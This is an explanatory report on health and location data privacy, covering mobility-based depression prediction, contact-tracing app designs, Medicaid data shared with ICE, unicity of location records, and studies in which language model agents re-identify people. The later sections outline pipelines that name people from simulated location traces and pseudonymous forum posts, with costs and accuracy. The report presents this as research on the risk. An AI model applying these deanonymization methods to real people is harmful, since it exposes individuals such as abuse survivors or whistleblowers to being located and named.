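A method can also perform worse when applied to a new group of people. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this for mental health in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples*. Earlier studies had suggested that a phone's location data could reveal depression, but most had used small groups of students. On a sample of 57 students, their procedure reached an AUROC of 0.82. On 5,262 people from across the United States, the same procedure reached only 0.57, barely better than guessing. More flexible models did not solve the problem.

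The researchers trained a new model on the larger sample using the same procedure, so the poor result cannot be explained just by applying a model trained on students to other people. A plausible explanation is that students at one university lead similar lives, which makes a week spent mostly at home stand out. Across a whole country, a week at home may reflect depression, a new baby or remote work. The result covers only location data, so it does not show whether typing, speech or sleep data would carry over better.

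### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known story about inferred health data concerns the US retailer Target and comes from Charles Duhigg's New York Times Magazine article *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012). A man complained at a Target store near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was still at school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, then called a few days later to apologise again. The father said he had since learned that his daughter was pregnant.

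The evidence for this story is thin, and it is best treated as an anecdote. Duhigg attributes it to an employee who took part in the conversation, and he names neither the family nor the manager. Target told Duhigg that almost all the statements in a summary of the reporting contained inaccurate information, but did not address them individually.

There is better evidence for Target's pregnancy-prediction programme itself. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, told Duhigg that the company had studied the purchases of women who signed up for its baby-shower registry. Pole identified about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain mineral supplements, that he could use together to calculate a pregnancy score and estimate the due date.

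Even if the conversation took place exactly as Duhigg describes, it would show little about the score's accuracy. A store that sends baby coupons to many thousands of women will reach some who are pregnant, and the cases where women threw the coupons away go unreported. The score's precision and recall would show how accurate it was, but Duhigg gives neither. The story would also show only that Target knew of the pregnancy before the father did, not that it knew before the daughter.

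### Benefits for public health

Predictions that are unreliable for individuals can still be useful for a population, because some of the errors cancel out. Many things can raise one person's resting heart rate, including a late night or too much wine. If resting heart rates rise in thousands of people across a state in the same week, influenza is a better explanation.

*Harnessing wearable device data to improve real-time state-level surveillance of influenza-like illness in the USA* (Radin et al., 2020) used heart rate and sleep data from 47,249 Fitbit users in five states. Adding these data to a model based on earlier official figures improved its estimates of influenza-like illness in all five states, raising the correlation with the official count by 0.12 on average. Health agencies receive reports from clinics with a delay, so a better estimate of the current week gives them more time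 to prepare.

Errors cancel out only if they are independent. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, failed when many people changed their behaviour at the same time. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer and colleagues (2014) report that it came to predict more than twice the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness shown in official figures. One likely cause was that Google had changed its search engine in ways that prompted more searches for health terms.

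In September 2020, England and Wales released the NHS COVID-19 app, which warned people who had been near someone with the virus. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated its effect through the end of 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings.

The researchers estimated the number of infections the app prevented in two ways. A model of how the warnings interrupted transmission gave 284,000, with a plausible range from 108,000 to 450,000. A comparison of neighbouring areas with similar characteristics but different levels of use gave 594,000, with a range from 317,000 to 914,000. The model depends on assumptions about how many people stayed at home after a warning, and in the comparison, areas where more people installed the app may have been more cautious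 in other ways. But even the lowest figure is a considerable benefit from an app that required its users to give up very little privacy.

About 6% of the people the app warned later tested positive, similar to the rate among contacts found by human tracers, so most of those it asked to stay at home probably had no infection to pass on. Such low precision would be indefensible in a criminal accusation, but here a mistaken warning kept someone at home for some days, while a correct one could stop a chain of infections.

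### Two designs for contact tracing

The NHS contact-tracing app could warn users without identifying who had met whom. Each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth, changed it several times an hour and stored the codes it received from nearby phones. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded the keys it had used to generate its codes. The other phones downloaded these keys and checked them against the codes they had stored. A phone displayed a warning if it found a match and the two phones had been close enough for long enough. Apple and Google had built this method into their phone operating systems.

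Singapore released a contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running the app exchanged changing codes over Bluetooth. The government issued the codes and could link each one to a registered user. When someone tested positive, their phone uploaded the codes it had received. The health ministry decoded them and contacted the people they identified.

| | NHS COVID-19 app | TraceTogether |
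|---|---|---|
| Identity on registration | None; the app asked for part of a postcode | Phone number and identity details |
| Upload after a positive test | The user's own keys | Codes from people the user had met |
| Who found the contacts | Other users' phones | The health ministry |
| Could officials list a person's contacts? | No | Yes, after an upload |

Singapore's design let tracers call people, check that they understood the instructions and see where an outbreak was spreading. In England and Wales, officials could not tell who had received a warning, so they could not follow up.

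The design also made the data useful for other purposes. Ministers had assured the public that TraceTogether was only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that police could obtain its data for criminal investigations under existing law. By then more than three quarters of residents were taking part, and police had already sought the data in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament passed a law the following month that limited police use of the data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism.

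There is a case for what the police did, since many people would want detectives to see a record that could help catch a murderer. Parliament evidently agreed. But people had joined because they were promised something different. If they expect governments to break such promises, fewer may join next time, and contact tracing works less well with fewer participants. The same question could hardly arise in England and Wales, where there was no central list of contacts for police to request.

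### Function creep

TraceTogether is a clear case of function creep, the reuse of data for a new purpose. Collecting data is usually the expensive part, so each further use of an existing database costs little. The officials who want the new use are often not the ones who made the original promise about the data.

Reusing health data for a new purpose is objectionable mainly when it breaks an assurance people relied on or turns the information against them. SleepFM also reused recordings that clinics had made for another purpose, but it might help patients like those who supplied them. Patients lose some control over their data when a hospital uses their old records for research, but they may lose much more when a health insurer passes their addresses to the immigration police.

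Function creep traditionally meant that a new user read the same facts as the original collector. AI also lets a new user infer information that the collector never had, for example by estimating dementia risk from a recording of snoring. Restricting access to diagnoses does not prevent this if the raw signals remain available.

### Medicaid data and immigration enforcement

The largest recent dispute over the reuse of health data concerns Medicaid records, not predictions made by a model. Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The states run it with a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), whose databases cover more than 78 million people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a longstanding policy against using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement.

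In 2025 the Trump administration reversed this. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a group of states, which later grew to 22, sued on 1 July. They allege that in early June CMS secretly transferred names, addresses, Medicaid numbers and immigration status to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. On 9 July, a formal agreement gave ICE direct access to two CMS databases.

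State officials and health care providers told the court that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding care, including emergency care, out of fear. These statements come from one side of a lawsuit, but the harm they describe does not depend on what ICE did with the data, because a parent may keep a sick child at home for fear that ICE might see the record.

In an order of 12 August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found nothing inherently unlawful in sharing such data for immigration enforcement, and noted that several statutes seemed to permit or even require it. But he found that the agencies had made no reasoned decision before abandoning a policy that states and patients relied on. He therefore barred them from sharing or using the suing states' data for immigration enforcement until they made one.

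The agencies reported in November that they had done so. On 29 December, Chhabria allowed them to share basic biographical, location and contact information. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that this permission covered immigrants without lawful status. The agencies still could not share anything else, because they had not explained what further data they wanted, why they needed them or what the risks were.

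The December order thus protected diagnoses and treatments better than addresses, in line with the usual idea of medical privacy. But an agency trying to find and deport someone has more use for a current address than for a blood test result. Health insurers tend to have accurate addresses because patients want to receive their letters and insurance cards.

#### The January transfer and the copies

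The order took effect on 6 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants' Medicaid data*. On 7 January, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some living in the country legally. Another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Federal officials later admitted that CMS had shared more in January than the order allowed.

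In March, the states asked the court to enforce its order. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Chhabria clarified the limits, as Adlin (2026) reported in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*. Chhabria warned that the government could not use the information if it could not be "sufficiently careful". In late May, the judge temporarily halted data sharing between CMS and ICE for immigration enforcement.

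ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received, but July court filings that Joffe-Block describes showed that it had not deleted every copy. CMS had accidentally sent ICE the January dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE staff deleted the new file, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, told the court that it was technologically difficult to confirm that staff had found every version of the file.

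The filings also showed that ICE had passed the January data to Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. When the states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir and other contractors had deleted the data, the government replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that they were no longer there. A redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file. Deleting a file from a chat does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Palantir did not immediately answer Joffe-Block's question about whether it had deleted the data.

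There is good evidence that CMS shared the data unlawfully, that ICE passed them on and that copies survived. The evidence about use is much weaker. The filings neither show nor rule out that anyone loaded the January dataset into ELITE or that ICE arrested anyone because of it. Briseno stated that ICE had not used the file for law enforcement, but this statement covered only the copy that CMS sent by mistake in the summer, which ICE deleted after discovering it, and not the original, which ICE had held since January. The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, complained in a separate lawsuit in April that the agencies had not disclosed everything they had shared or would share.

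#### Further court decisions

By July, the government was also asking Chhabria to let ICE receive data on a wider range of noncitizens, potentially everyone without permanent status. The states replied that an agency unable to find the Medicaid records it already held should not receive more.

On 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* in Becker's. The judge was also sceptical that ICE should have the data of two groups with temporary permission to stay: people who came to the country as children and are protected under the DACA programme, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to nationals of countries in crisis. Chhabria saw no reason why lawful residence should count only if it was permanent. The judge did not set the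 exact boundary and ordered the two sides to negotiate it, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* also reports.

Courts elsewhere have ruled differently in similar disputes. In June 2026, a judge temporarily stopped Tennessee from giving immigration authorities information about hundreds of sick and disabled immigrant children in a health care assistance programme, according to ABC News' *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now* (2026). In New York, a federal judge refused to block the US health department's plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, because the nonprofits that had sued failed to show that the recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

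## Location records and how they identify people

An agency can get someone's address from their phone's location records instead of from a health insurer. A phone is usually at its owner's home overnight, so a few weeks of records reveal the home, and often the workplace, clinic and place of worship. Companies that sell these records usually remove the names and call the result anonymous. How anonymous it is depends on how many known places and times it takes to single out one person's record among millions, and on how easily someone can then attach a name to it.

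### Where location records come from

When someone uses a mobile phone to call or text, the network operator records which nearby antenna handled it. The antenna's position gives only a rough location for the phone. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) uses phone data in which each entry placed a phone within about one square kilometre and a particular hour. A phone that goes unused all day may leave no such entry.

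A phone or car can also calculate its position from satellite signals, most commonly from the US Global Positioning System (GPS). John Krumm of Microsoft lent GPS receivers to drivers for *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007). While a car was moving, its receiver typically recorded its position every 6 seconds, or every 64 metres.

Phones can combine GPS with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile network signals, sometimes determining their position to within metres (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* shows that Wi-Fi alone can also reveal where someone is. The median student's phone in the study detected 22,000 routers, but knowing the positions of about 20 of them was enough to locate a student 90% of the time.

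Apps pass on many of these positions. Macdonald names Instagram, Tinder and Candy Crush among the apps that can collect a phone's location, which may then reach advertisers, data brokers or the police. (In *Chatrie v. United States*, the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that police conduct a search when they use a warrant to obtain the location histories of phones near a crime scene.) *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes one broker's dataset of more than 50 billion points, collected from 12 million US phones over a few months. That is about 4,000 points per phone, or a few dozen a day. They are probably spread unevenly, because an app may report a position more than once a minute while in use and then not at all for hours.

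Photos are a sparser source of location data because a phone adds only one geotag per picture, and only if the owner allows it. The tag is as precise as the phone's own location estimate at that moment, but anyone can delete it before sharing the file.

### Locations inferred from photos

Vision-language models, trained on images and text together, can often work out where a photo was taken from what it shows, even if its geo-tag has been deleted. According to *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), terrain, vegetation and the density of buildings usually narrow the location down to a region, and small, distinctive details can narrow it further. The paper's photo-editing experiments provide good evidence that small details matter. When software altered a few details to suggest a different place, the share of photos that a model placed within a kilometre of the true location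 fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, although the pictures looked much the same.

In February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International and university researchers published *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on this ability funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. The report draws on tests described in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 25 models photos from four collections, without metadata, and asked where they were taken.

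The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within a kilometre of the correct location. It placed 23% and 19% of the photos in two Flickr collections within the same distance. For street-level pictures from around the world, it placed 12% within 100 kilometres. About 85% of the photos in the social media collection contained text, which can reveal a location. The 61% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of posting a photo that shows a legible shop sign, but not to the risk of posting a photo of a back garden.

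Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and researchers have since given newer ones harder tests. Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos without landmarks or other direct signs of location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a photo. In *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the later Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photos within a kilometre, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) used a different set of photos and a stricter limit of 500 metres, within which Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 11.1% and GPT-5.5 placed 5.3%. Current models thus fail to place most ordinary photos within a kilometre, but someone who posts dozens of outdoor photos should expect some of them to reveal a location.

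Jiang and colleagues also found that tests had overstated how well specialised systems work. These systems compare a photo with a large collection of pictures whose locations are known. In one common test, 75% of the photos came from photographers who also had pictures in the collection. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the collection, the leading specialised system placed only 12.1% of the test photos within a kilometre. When they instead removed the same number of pictures mostly at random, it placed 25.1%. The system had partly relied on similarities between pictures by the same photographer, which often share a camera, a style and a region. The earlier scores therefore overstated the threat to someone who has never posted a photo with its location. People who have posted many such photos may be easier to locate.

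A photo located to within a kilometre, with a known date and time, shows roughly where someone was at a particular moment. This is too imprecise to give an address, since a circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres and can contain thousands of homes. But a few such facts can be enough to find that person's record in a dataset without names.

### How few points single someone out

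Unicity is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out using a given number of known points. A point is a place and a time, such as a particular railway station between eight and nine on Monday morning. A set of points singles out a person if nobody else in the dataset was at all of those places at those times.

Suppose a dataset covers a million people, and each known point fits 1% of them. If the points are independent, the number of other people who fit all of them is, on average,

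(*N* − 1) × *q*^*p*

where *N* is the number of people in the dataset, *q* is the share who fit each point and *p* is the number of points.

| Known points | Other people who fit, on average | Chance that nobody else fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 100 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each location point cuts the number of candidates to a hundredth, as a signal with a likelihood ratio of 100 would. A larger population gives little protection. Among 60 million people, four points would leave an average of 0.6 other people who match, and a fifth point would reduce that to 0.006.

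The points could come from a colleague's memory, a receipt or a social media post. Photos are less reliable if a model has to infer their location. If a model places each photo within a kilometre about a quarter of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get four photos in a row right only about 0.4% of the time. It may do better with photos from one person's account, because a photo that reveals the town makes the others easier to place.

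### Why real movements are not independent

People return to the same places, so a second point often adds much less than the first. Suppose 10,000 people are in a business district at ten on Tuesday morning. Most of them probably work there, so 8,000 might be there again at ten on Wednesday, compared with only 100 if the points were independent. Knowing that someone was there on both days would then narrow the candidates only from 10,000 to 8,000.

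Movements are regular enough that an ideal algorithm might predict a phone user's location up to 93% of the time, according to an analysis of 50,000 people cited in *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution*. Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested models that ignore these regularities. Models that scattered people's usual places at random across the country, or had people visit all their places equally often, overstated unicity, as did a simple combinatorial model.

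Some pairs of locations, such as a person's home and workplace, can identify that person because few people share both. Even neighbours mostly work in different places. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge calculated how many US workers have the same combination of home and workplace. When both locations were known to the census block, the smallest area the US census uses, the median was 1, meaning the worker alone. The median was 21 for the larger census tract and 34,980 for the county.

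### Measured unicity

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known measurement of how easily location records identify people. It used fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, with each location known to the nearest antenna and hour. Four points, each giving a place and time, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

Critics replied that a dataset of 1.5 million people is small for a phone company, and that in a larger one more people would share the same points with someone else. El Emam and co-authors estimated from another dataset that four points would single out only about 1% of some 20 million people.

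Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this objection on three months of records for a million people. Unicity fell slowly as they added people. With three known points, it fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. With four points, it was 98% among a million.

They also found a flaw in El Emam's method, which always gives the lowest possible estimate because it assumes that everyone in the full dataset is either unique or matches exactly one other person. When they applied it to a sample of 200,000 people from their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the measured figure was 69%.

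None of these studies measured unicity directly for a whole country. Farzanehfar and colleagues built a model from the million records and estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They also derived a minimum that does not depend on the model but assumes that people's routes are independent of one another. That minimum is 22% for four points and 87% for five. When they varied the model's assumptions widely for a population of 20 million, the result for four points ranged from 43% to 100%. The 93% is therefore uncertain, but even by the low estimates, four points would single out millions of people.

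Unicity also depends on how often phones leave records. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that in data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, four points singled out only about 75% of people, and more points raised this to no more than about 80%. Only 37% of mobile users there made frequent calls, compared with 80% in the United States, and a phone that leaves few records reveals less of its owner's route. Apps that report a phone's position all day reduce this protection.

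### 100,000 trajectories from Japan

Publishers of location data can hide the city and dates to try to stop anyone from using a person's known whereabouts to find their record. The Japanese dataset *YJMob100K* did this for 100,000 phone users. It divided an undisclosed city into 500-metre squares, rounded times to the half hour and numbered the 75 days instead of dating them. Someone who knew that a colleague had been at the exhibition centre on 3 November would not have known which square or day to look up.

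Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) recovered both the city and the dates in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* They found the city by comparing the density of records across the squares with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They also flipped and rotated the data in case the publisher had changed its orientation. Nagoya was by far the best match.

They worked out the dates from people's daily routines. Activity followed a weekly pattern, with five extra days off, one of them a Tuesday. Between 2015 and 2024, only the period starting on 15 September 2019 had public holidays on all the matching days. With that start date, a day when activity fell sharply was 12 October, when Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan.

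With the city and dates restored, ordinary knowledge about a person can again help identify them. One point singled out about 13% of the 100,000 users, two points about 97%, and three almost everyone. The combination of home and workplace was unique for about 68% of users, and adding a third frequently visited place raised this to 91%.

Two points were enough to single out 97% of people in the Nagoya data but only 69% in the data Farzanehfar and colleagues used. This is unsurprising because the Nagoya data has squares a quarter of the size, time periods half as long and a tenth as many people. It also leaves out people whose phones left too few records. More importantly, it includes only a small part of Nagoya's population of more than two million. Even if only one record fits two known points, it may belong to someone else, because the person sought may not be in the dataset.

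### From a unique record to a name

Mishra and colleagues deliberately named nobody, and neither did the other unicity studies. An obvious objection is that a route can be unique without anyone being able to tell whose it is. A dataset might contain a million such routes and still do little harm.

The objection's strength depends on what the person with the data already knows. A violent former partner already knows a woman's name. If he also knows where she was on four occasions, he can find the one record that fits and learn where she lives now. Unicity is a fairly direct measure of the danger to someone in her position.

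By contrast, a company or agency that buys millions of records without a particular person in mind has the routes but needs a source that connects them with names. Unicity does not show whether such a source exists, so the objection is correct on this point. The only way to answer it is to try to name the people in the records.

In 2007, Krumm used at least two weeks of GPS data from each of 172 drivers to estimate where they lived. His best method took the median of the places where the car last stopped each day. It came within about 60 metres of the true home for half the drivers. He then looked up the nearest name in an online phone directory.

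At best, the method correctly named 9 of the 172 drivers, or 5%. A large part of the problem was that the directory listed only 33% of the drivers, about 57 people, at their own address. The method could be expected to name only these people, and it named about 16% of them. Another 13% of the drivers lived in buildings with several homes, where a parked car does not show which home is the driver's.

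### Naming people with language model agents

Thees and colleagues repeated the attempt with language model agents that could search the web. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the researchers use their home and work addresses for this purpose. The researchers then simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and, if they had one, workplace. They added random errors, gaps and invented leisure stops, using a real broker's dataset as a guide.

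For each trace, agents estimated where the person lived and worked, found the addresses and checked what kind of building the home was in. They then looked for people connected with both places and checked the best candidate against other public sources. If the evidence at any stage was too weak, the system stopped without giving a name. It used only public information and did not contact anyone.

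The researchers searched the web themselves to find out who could be named at all. They judged that public sources were enough to name 25 of the 43 people. For two others, the sources led to the right household but not the specific person. The researchers could not identify the remaining 16.

| According to the researchers' search | Correct name | Wrong name | Household only | No result | Total |
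|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person could be named | 18 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Only household could be found | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither could be found | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 18 | 1 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The system correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be named, a recall of 72%. Of the 19 names it gave, 18 were correct, a precision of 95%. Some of its failures were close. In the two cases in the first row where it found only the household, it still had the right surname. In two of the five cases without a result, it found the right name but did not report it because it rated the evidence too weak.

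Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without human help. All 43 attempts together cost less than $100 in model fees and, with several running at the same time, took less than a day. The researchers did not time a human investigator on the same task, so they could not measure how much effort the agents saved.

The results are a partial answer to the objection. Some people can be identified from a location record that doesn't include their name, and identifying them no longer takes a skilled investigator. The study does not show how large this group is in any country.

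### How far the comparison and the results go

Agents named 42% of all participants, compared with Krumm's 5%, but better AI is only one possible reason for the difference.

| | Krumm | Thees and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 172 drivers | 43 volunteers |
| Location data | Real GPS records from cars | Simulated records around real addresses |
| Sources of names | One online phone directory | Registers, directories, company websites, social media and news |
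| Correctly named | 9 (5%) | 18 (42%) |
| Could be named | About 57 | 25 |
| Named, of those who could be | About 16% | 72% |

Among people who could be named, the share identified rose from about 16% to 72%, which is still a large improvement. But the later study had far more public information to search, and its simulated records always clustered around the right address. Thees and colleagues did not try a simpler program on the same records and sources, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the agents. The last row also depends on how hard the researchers looked for people who could be named. If a more persistent search had found 30 such people, the agents' recall would have been 60%.

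The 43 participants were a small convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily recruit. Many were easy to find online, as company websites named 33 of them and a public residential register listed 19. Switzerland also has a national register that shows the type of building at an address and how many homes it contains. Agents might have to rely on poorer information elsewhere.

Apartment blocks are the most serious obstacle to identification. A phone's coordinates may identify the building but not the flat, so dozens of residents may fit equally well. The system was designed to stop in such cases unless other evidence was unusually strong. Twenty-one participants lived in single-household buildings, and results would probably be worse in a city where almost everyone lives in a flat. A workplace can sometimes identify the resident, if only one person in the building works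 there and a public source mentions it.

The 95% precision is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 names. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to almost 100%. Precision would be lower in a population where fewer people could be identified from public sources. The system gave a wrong name to one of the 18 people who could not be identified that way. If only 100 people in every 1,000 could be identified, the same rates would produce 72 correct names and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 59%. This estimate is weak because it relies on a single error, but it shows why the sample's precision cannot be assumed to hold for a broker's whole database.

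Real records could be harder or easier to work with than the simulated ones. Noisier positions would make it harder to find the right house. But the leisure stops in the experiment were invented and could only mislead the agents, while real ones contain information. If a trace shows someone at the same sports ground every Thursday evening, a club's published team list may help decide which of two neighbours the trace belongs to.

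## Finding people and patterns in large databases

Searching a large database may involve any of four tasks. Retrieval means fetching the records of a person the searcher already has in mind, such as a patient's address in the Medicaid files. Record linkage means determining which entries in different databases belong to the same person. Trait inference means estimating something that isn't in the records, such as a bank customer's politics. Pattern discovery means searching for regularities that nobody specified in advance, perhaps a group of accounts that always move money on the same day, and only then examining the people behind them.

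Retrieval can miss a misfiled record, linkage can merge two people's records, inference can assign someone a false trait, and pattern discovery can turn up a coincidence. Pattern discovery also produces suspects from the data, whereas a detective who retrieves a suspect's records already has a reason to look at that person.

A 2007 US law requires federal agencies to report to Congress on "data mining", which it limits to searches for a pattern or anomaly that indicates terrorism or crime. The *2024 Data Mining Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives the definition. The definition excludes searches that start from a particular person or group, so an agency can retrieve and link suspects' records on a vast scale without having to report it as data mining.

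### How record linkage weighs evidence

Many databases do not share a personal number that would make it easy to link their records, and names are a poor substitute. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) mentions a database of medical papers in which 15,980 publications had an author called "J. Lee". Software therefore compares several fields, such as name, sex, year of birth and postcode, and gives each matching field a weight.

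The weight depends on two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the probability that a field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Because people move house and clerks mistype, *m* is below 1. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, *m*/*u* is a likelihood ratio like those in the odds formula for faces and gaits. If the field differs, the ratio is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). The figures below are invented.

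| Field | *m* | *u* | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Year of birth | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | 800 | 0.2 |

Suppose the other database has a million candidates and exactly one is the right person. A candidate who agrees on all three fields has about a 7% chance of being that person. If both records also have the surname Smith, and 1% of the population is called Smith, the chance rises to about 88%. With a surname that only one person in 100,000 has, it exceeds 99.9%. Disagreement on a field lowers the odds, by a factor of 50 for sex but only five for postcode.

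Fellegi and Sunter turned this into a formal rule in 1969. The rule links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and leaves the rest for a clerk to examine. They proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves the clerk fewer pairs. But in practice their method usually treats the fields as independent. Twin sisters who live together share a surname, sex, year of birth and postcode, so multiplying the ratios would make them look like one person.

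Computers were linking large sets of records long before modern AI. In 1959, Newcombe and colleagues linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. Comparing every birth with every marriage would have taken 3.9 billion comparisons, so their computer compared only records whose family names sounded alike. It found 98.3% of the true matches, and only 0.7% of its links were wrong. At ten records a minute, the whole job would have taken about 57 hours.

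When records are messier, even a careful reader can be unable to tell whether two of them describe the same person. Binette and Steorts describe two reports of killings in El Salvador's civil war, one of a Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and the other of a "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and municipality. A scanning error probably garbled the second name, but the reports could also describe a father and son. Requiring records to match exactly also causes errors. Under one version of a law in the US state of Georgia, a typing error could put a voter's registration on hold.

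### Reading free text

These methods work only after somebody has sorted the data into matching fields. A forum comment has no field for occupation or home, but if someone writes that they missed their shift on the ward because the ferry was cancelled again, a human reader would guess that they work in a hospital and depend on a ferry.

Older investigative software mostly looked for identifiers that two databases shared, such as a name or a phone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives the example of FALCON-SA, a Palantir tool that ICE has used to link government and commercial records. Language models can read the ferry comment as written. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability is enough to connect pseudonymous accounts with their owners.

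The method has four stages. In the *extract* stage, a language model condenses all of an account's posts into a short profile, with details such as occupation, city and interests. In the *search* stage, software converts the profiles into embeddings and shortlists the 15 or 100 closest candidates, depending on the test. In the *reason* stage, a language model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the most likely match or none. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice. In the *calibrate* stage, the system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold, which trades recall for precision.

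Comparing embeddings comes first because it takes little enough computation to do for millions of candidates, but it often fails to put the right person at the top. Reasoning is better at that but takes too much computation to apply to everyone, so it comes second.

In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of the technology forum Hacker News. The table shows the share they found at two levels of precision.

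| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method adapts one that researchers used in 2008 to connect anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. It compares 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight, much as record linkage does. A language model had already extracted these attributes from the forum posts, so the classical method also benefited from machine reading, but it lost any information that did not fit one of the attributes. The 45.1% figure is only approximate, because Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same pool and precision in a separate analysis of pool size.

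A harder test used only opinions about films. The researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between the discussion site's largest film community and five smaller ones, then tried to match the halves. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of users, while the classical method matched none. Almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of users with ten or more. In another test, the researchers split users' whole comment histories in time, with a year's gap between the halves, and matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

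Lermen and colleagues also gave language model agents a summary of an account and had them search the web for its owner. Of 338 Hacker News users, the agents named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to name the rest, so 90% of the names they gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Reddit, the agents correctly named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, many of whom wrote little about their employers or projects.

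Most of these people had not been hiding their identities. The exception was the scientists in a set of 125 interviews about their use of AI, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers tested the agents on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. The agents named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no answer key to check against, but their judgement is plausible because a description of someone's research can lead straight to a published paper.

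### Harder targets and larger pools

The Hacker News users were easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. They had all linked to their LinkedIn pages in their forum biographies. The researchers removed names, web addresses and account handles, but kept details such as universities, cities and the names of colleagues, which a whistleblower would probably have avoided mentioning. Tests that split one account in two have a different weakness, because someone with a secret second account may use it to discuss different things.

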